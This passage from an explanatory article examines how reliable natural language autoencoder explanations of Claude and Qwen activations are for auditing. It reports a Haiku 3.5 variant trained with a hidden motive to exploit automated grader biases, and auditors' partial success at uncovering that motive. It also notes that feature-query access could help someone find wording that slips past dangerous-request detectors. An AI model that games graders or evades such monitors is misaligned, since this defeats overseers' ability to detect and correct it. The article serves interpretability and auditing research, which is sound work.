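Their example is an explanation with two parts. One lists words that activate the state, such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", and the other claims that the model is choosing to break bad news gently. The word list may be enough for the reconstructor to find the right activation. If so, deleting the claim about bad news would not change the score. Replacing it with a false claim, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class, would lower the score only to the extent that the new words changed the reconstruction. An intervention on the state could distinguish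 the versions, because only the original correctly predicts how the model will then behave.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have some evidence that truth affects reconstruction. Deleting true statements from explanations worsened the reconstruction more than deleting false ones. Deleting false statements related to the text also worsened it more than deleting unrelated false ones. Šekrst and Geld reply that they would expect this if statements closer to the right topic help the reconstructor more, since true statements are usually the closest. They also point out that all the deleted statements were about the input text, so the experiment didn't test any statement about the model's reasoning.

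They make a similar objection to the evidence on test awareness. The comparisons show that something in the model differs between tests and real use, but the difference could be a reaction to artificial prompts or to a benchmark's format. Some of Anthropic's own examples make this plausible. One explanation was counted as showing awareness even though it contained only the observation that the text was consistent with the SWE-bench format. A model that has seen many such problems could recognise the format without drawing any conclusion about its situation.

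The best evidence against the objection comes from experiments that edit an explanation and predict the effect. In one, Opus 4.6 was about to finish a couplet, and the NLA's explanation suggested that the model planned to rhyme with "rabbit". The team changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the explanation, along with related words, passed both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the results to the model's activation. "Rabbit" disappeared from the end of the line, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, though the steering worked only about half of the time. Replacing the activation with the reconstruction from the edited explanation had no effect on Opus 4.6, but it worked on the smaller Claude Haiku 3.5, with an NLA for the layer where earlier research had located the planning.

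Putting "mouse" into an explanation might simply make the model more likely to write "mouse". The team's second experiment avoids this problem. They asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but a formula in the system prompt rewarded even ones, and the model usually gave an even number. They changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation and steered the model with the difference. The model then gave odd numbers more often, and the edit worked better than a random change of the same kind.

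This test provides more evidence than a reconstruction score, because the team predicted a change in behaviour and then observed it. Šekrst and Geld accept that the state influences the choice, but not that this makes it a belief about rewards. The edit may work like an extra instruction that even numbers are bad. They are right that the experiment can't settle whether to call the state a belief, but for many safety purposes it would be enough to know that the state carries information about rewards and affects the answer.

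The experiment's reliability is a more practical problem. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the model's preference for even numbers changed with small details of the prompt, and that the result "appears non-replicable on the public API", which customers use to access Claude. Outsiders apparently can't reproduce the behaviour that the NLA was supposed to explain, let alone the intervention.

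Šekrst and Geld's most serious point is that independent checks are hardest to find where they matter most. Researchers can look for faulty training data, but they have no record of what a deceptive model really intends. Anthropic's nearest substitute for such a record is a version of Haiku 3.5 that it trained to have a hidden motive. The model learned from a fictitious Oxford paper that automated graders have biases, such as a bias toward chocolate in recipes, and it exploited them.

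Another Claude model then acted as the auditor and tried to find the motive. With an NLA but no access to the training data, it succeeded 12% to 15% of the time, compared with less than 3% without the NLA. SAEs did not reliably help. They turned up a feature for chocolate in recipes, for example, but none for the biases of graders in general. The team had trained both the SAE and the NLA on generic text, without the fictitious paper.

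This known-answer test provides a ground truth, but at least 85% of the audits still ended without an answer. The result also depended on the layer. An NLA trained on a later layer mentioned individual biases but not the motive behind them. The team had also added a clause to the grading instructions to credit evidence from inside the model, because it thought the older instructions undervalued such evidence. The change may well be fair, but an outside auditor would want to vary decisions like this.

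Šekrst and Geld propose that NLA reports separate the part of an explanation that identifies a state from the part that describes what the state does. Developers would test a sample of the claims about what states do by intervention and mark the rest as hypotheses. They would also publish how often the checkable statements are false, as a minimum estimate of the error rate for the uncheckable ones. This estimate assumes that statements about reasoning are at least as unreliable as statements about the text, which is plausible but unproven.

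Šekrst and Geld show that a high FVE can't be used to determine how often an NLA gives a false account of what a state does. They didn't run any experiments, so their argument doesn't establish how often this happens.

### Tests on open models

Anthropic released its training code and NLAs for several open models, and Neuronpedia hosts a demonstration where people can read the explanations. Training an NLA is expensive, but a well-funded university group could afford it. For Google's Gemma 3 27B, the main stage of training took a day and a half on 16 high-end graphics processors.

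Bazzani and Mossing trained their own NLAs on Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba. This isn't an independent replication, because Mossing works at Anthropic and helped develop the original method, and Bazzani took part in an Anthropic fellowship. But their tests have known answers, and they published the code.

In one test, Qwen had to guess a writer's first language, such as Thai or Urdu, or when a passage of prose was written. It usually did better when it read NLA explanations of its own activations than when it read the text itself. This suggests the explanations contain information Qwen has but doesn't report. Claude Opus 4.8 did much better still from the text alone, so an auditor with a stronger model might not need the NLA for such questions.

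Another test comes closer to Šekrst and Geld's concern because it is about why the model gave a wrong answer. Qwen saw 31 multiple-choice questions, each with a mark beside one option. The mark was beside the right answer in the first 30 questions and beside a wrong one in the last. The mark had caused the error if Qwen chose the marked option but answered correctly without the mark, and had not if Qwen gave the same wrong answer either way. A language model then read the NLA explanation and estimated whether the mark had caused the error.

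Results on this test improved during the first 100 of 500 rounds of training, then stopped improving. None of Bazzani and Mossing's changes to the method helped. They cite a study by Adam Karvonen and three co-authors, which found that NLAs were no better than the transcript alone for predicting whether a change to the prompt would change a model's behaviour, possibly because a single activation contains little information about what the model would have done in other circumstances. There is little evidence so far that NLAs are good at identifying the causes of a model's behaviour, which auditors often most want to know.

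Two other results show directly that better reconstruction does not guarantee more useful explanations. After the first 100 rounds, the explanations became less informative about how Qwen solved maths problems and about the age of texts, while reconstruction continued to improve. Bazzani and Mossing also gave the verbalizer the activations of 12 neighbouring tokens, and its explanations then copied an average of 11 consecutive tokens from the text, compared with about 3 for the standard version.

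Copying helps because a reconstructor can recover much of an activation from the text that produced it. A reconstructor given only the last 12 tokens, with no explanation, reached an FVE of 0.64, compared with about 0.8 for the NLA. Like Chen's explanation-free rules, this result serves as a baseline, and it makes the NLA's score much less impressive. The comparison applies only to this version of the NLA, and Bazzani and Mossing saw no sign that copying had worsened its results on their tests.

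Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), a team from outside Anthropic, report in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* that with standard training, explanations become more useful for predicting the model's behaviour but also contain more and more unsupported details. This is less favourable than the result from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who found a roughly constant rate of false statements. The two teams may have counted differently, since an unsupported detail isn't always false. Lek and colleagues propose training the reconstructor to predict a range of possible activations instead of a single one.

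Bazzani and Mossing reduced the number of false statements by having Claude reward accurate ones. When they did this throughout training, the explanations became vague, so they limited it to a short final stage. Someone comparing NLAs only by their share of true statements could therefore prefer the one with the vaguest explanations.

None of this tests the explanations that Anthropic published for Claude. An NLA for Qwen differs in its model, layer and amount of training. Studies on open models can show which kinds of statement tend to be unreliable, but they can't show whether Opus 4.6 suspected a test on a particular occasion. They may be more informative about closely related models. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that an NLA trained for one model also works on lightly fine-tuned versions of it, with little loss in the variance explained.

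### How developers could allow more checks

A developer can't easily release an NLA for a closed model, because the verbalizer is a modified copy of the whole model and publishing it would come close to publishing the model itself. Publishing an SAE would reveal much less, but its dimensions would still show the size of the activations it reads, and Templeton and colleagues kept the size of Claude 3 Sonnet secret. An SAE is also of little use without access to the model's activations.

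For features, the easiest remedy would be for developers to publish activations on a fixed set of public texts. OpenAI did this for GPT-2 XL, and a developer could do the same for a closed model without releasing its weights. Outsiders could then recompute scores, shuffle the explanations and look for shortcuts. The texts would have to include a random sample, and preferably some near misses chosen in advance by outsiders. Otherwise, the developer's choice of texts would limit what outsiders could learn from the data.

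Query access would let outsiders check much more. They would submit a sentence and get back one named feature's activation on each token. Huang and colleagues' precision test used about 20 sentences per explanation, so testing 100 labels would take only about 2,000 queries. If the interface also let people steer a feature, they could repeat Gur-Arieh and colleagues' test of whether a description predicts the feature's effect on the output. The main risk is that someone could use the interface to find wording that avoids activating a feature meant to detect dangerous requests. A developer could reduce this risk by limiting access to approved researchers or leaving out some features. For NLAs, compute is a further obstacle, since each explanation takes up to 500 tokens to generate.

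Outsiders would still lack some evidence, including early versions of a model, redacted prompts and training data. Checking the Russian-language case, for instance, would require all three or something close to it. Only auditors working inside the company could do that. The public would have to rely on their word, unless the auditors could publish their test sentences and results.

In September 2026, Anthropic committed to embedding outside evaluators in the company, and OpenAI promised to do the same. By early October, nothing published indicated that these evaluators, or any other outside auditors, had tested feature labels or NLA explanations for a closed model.
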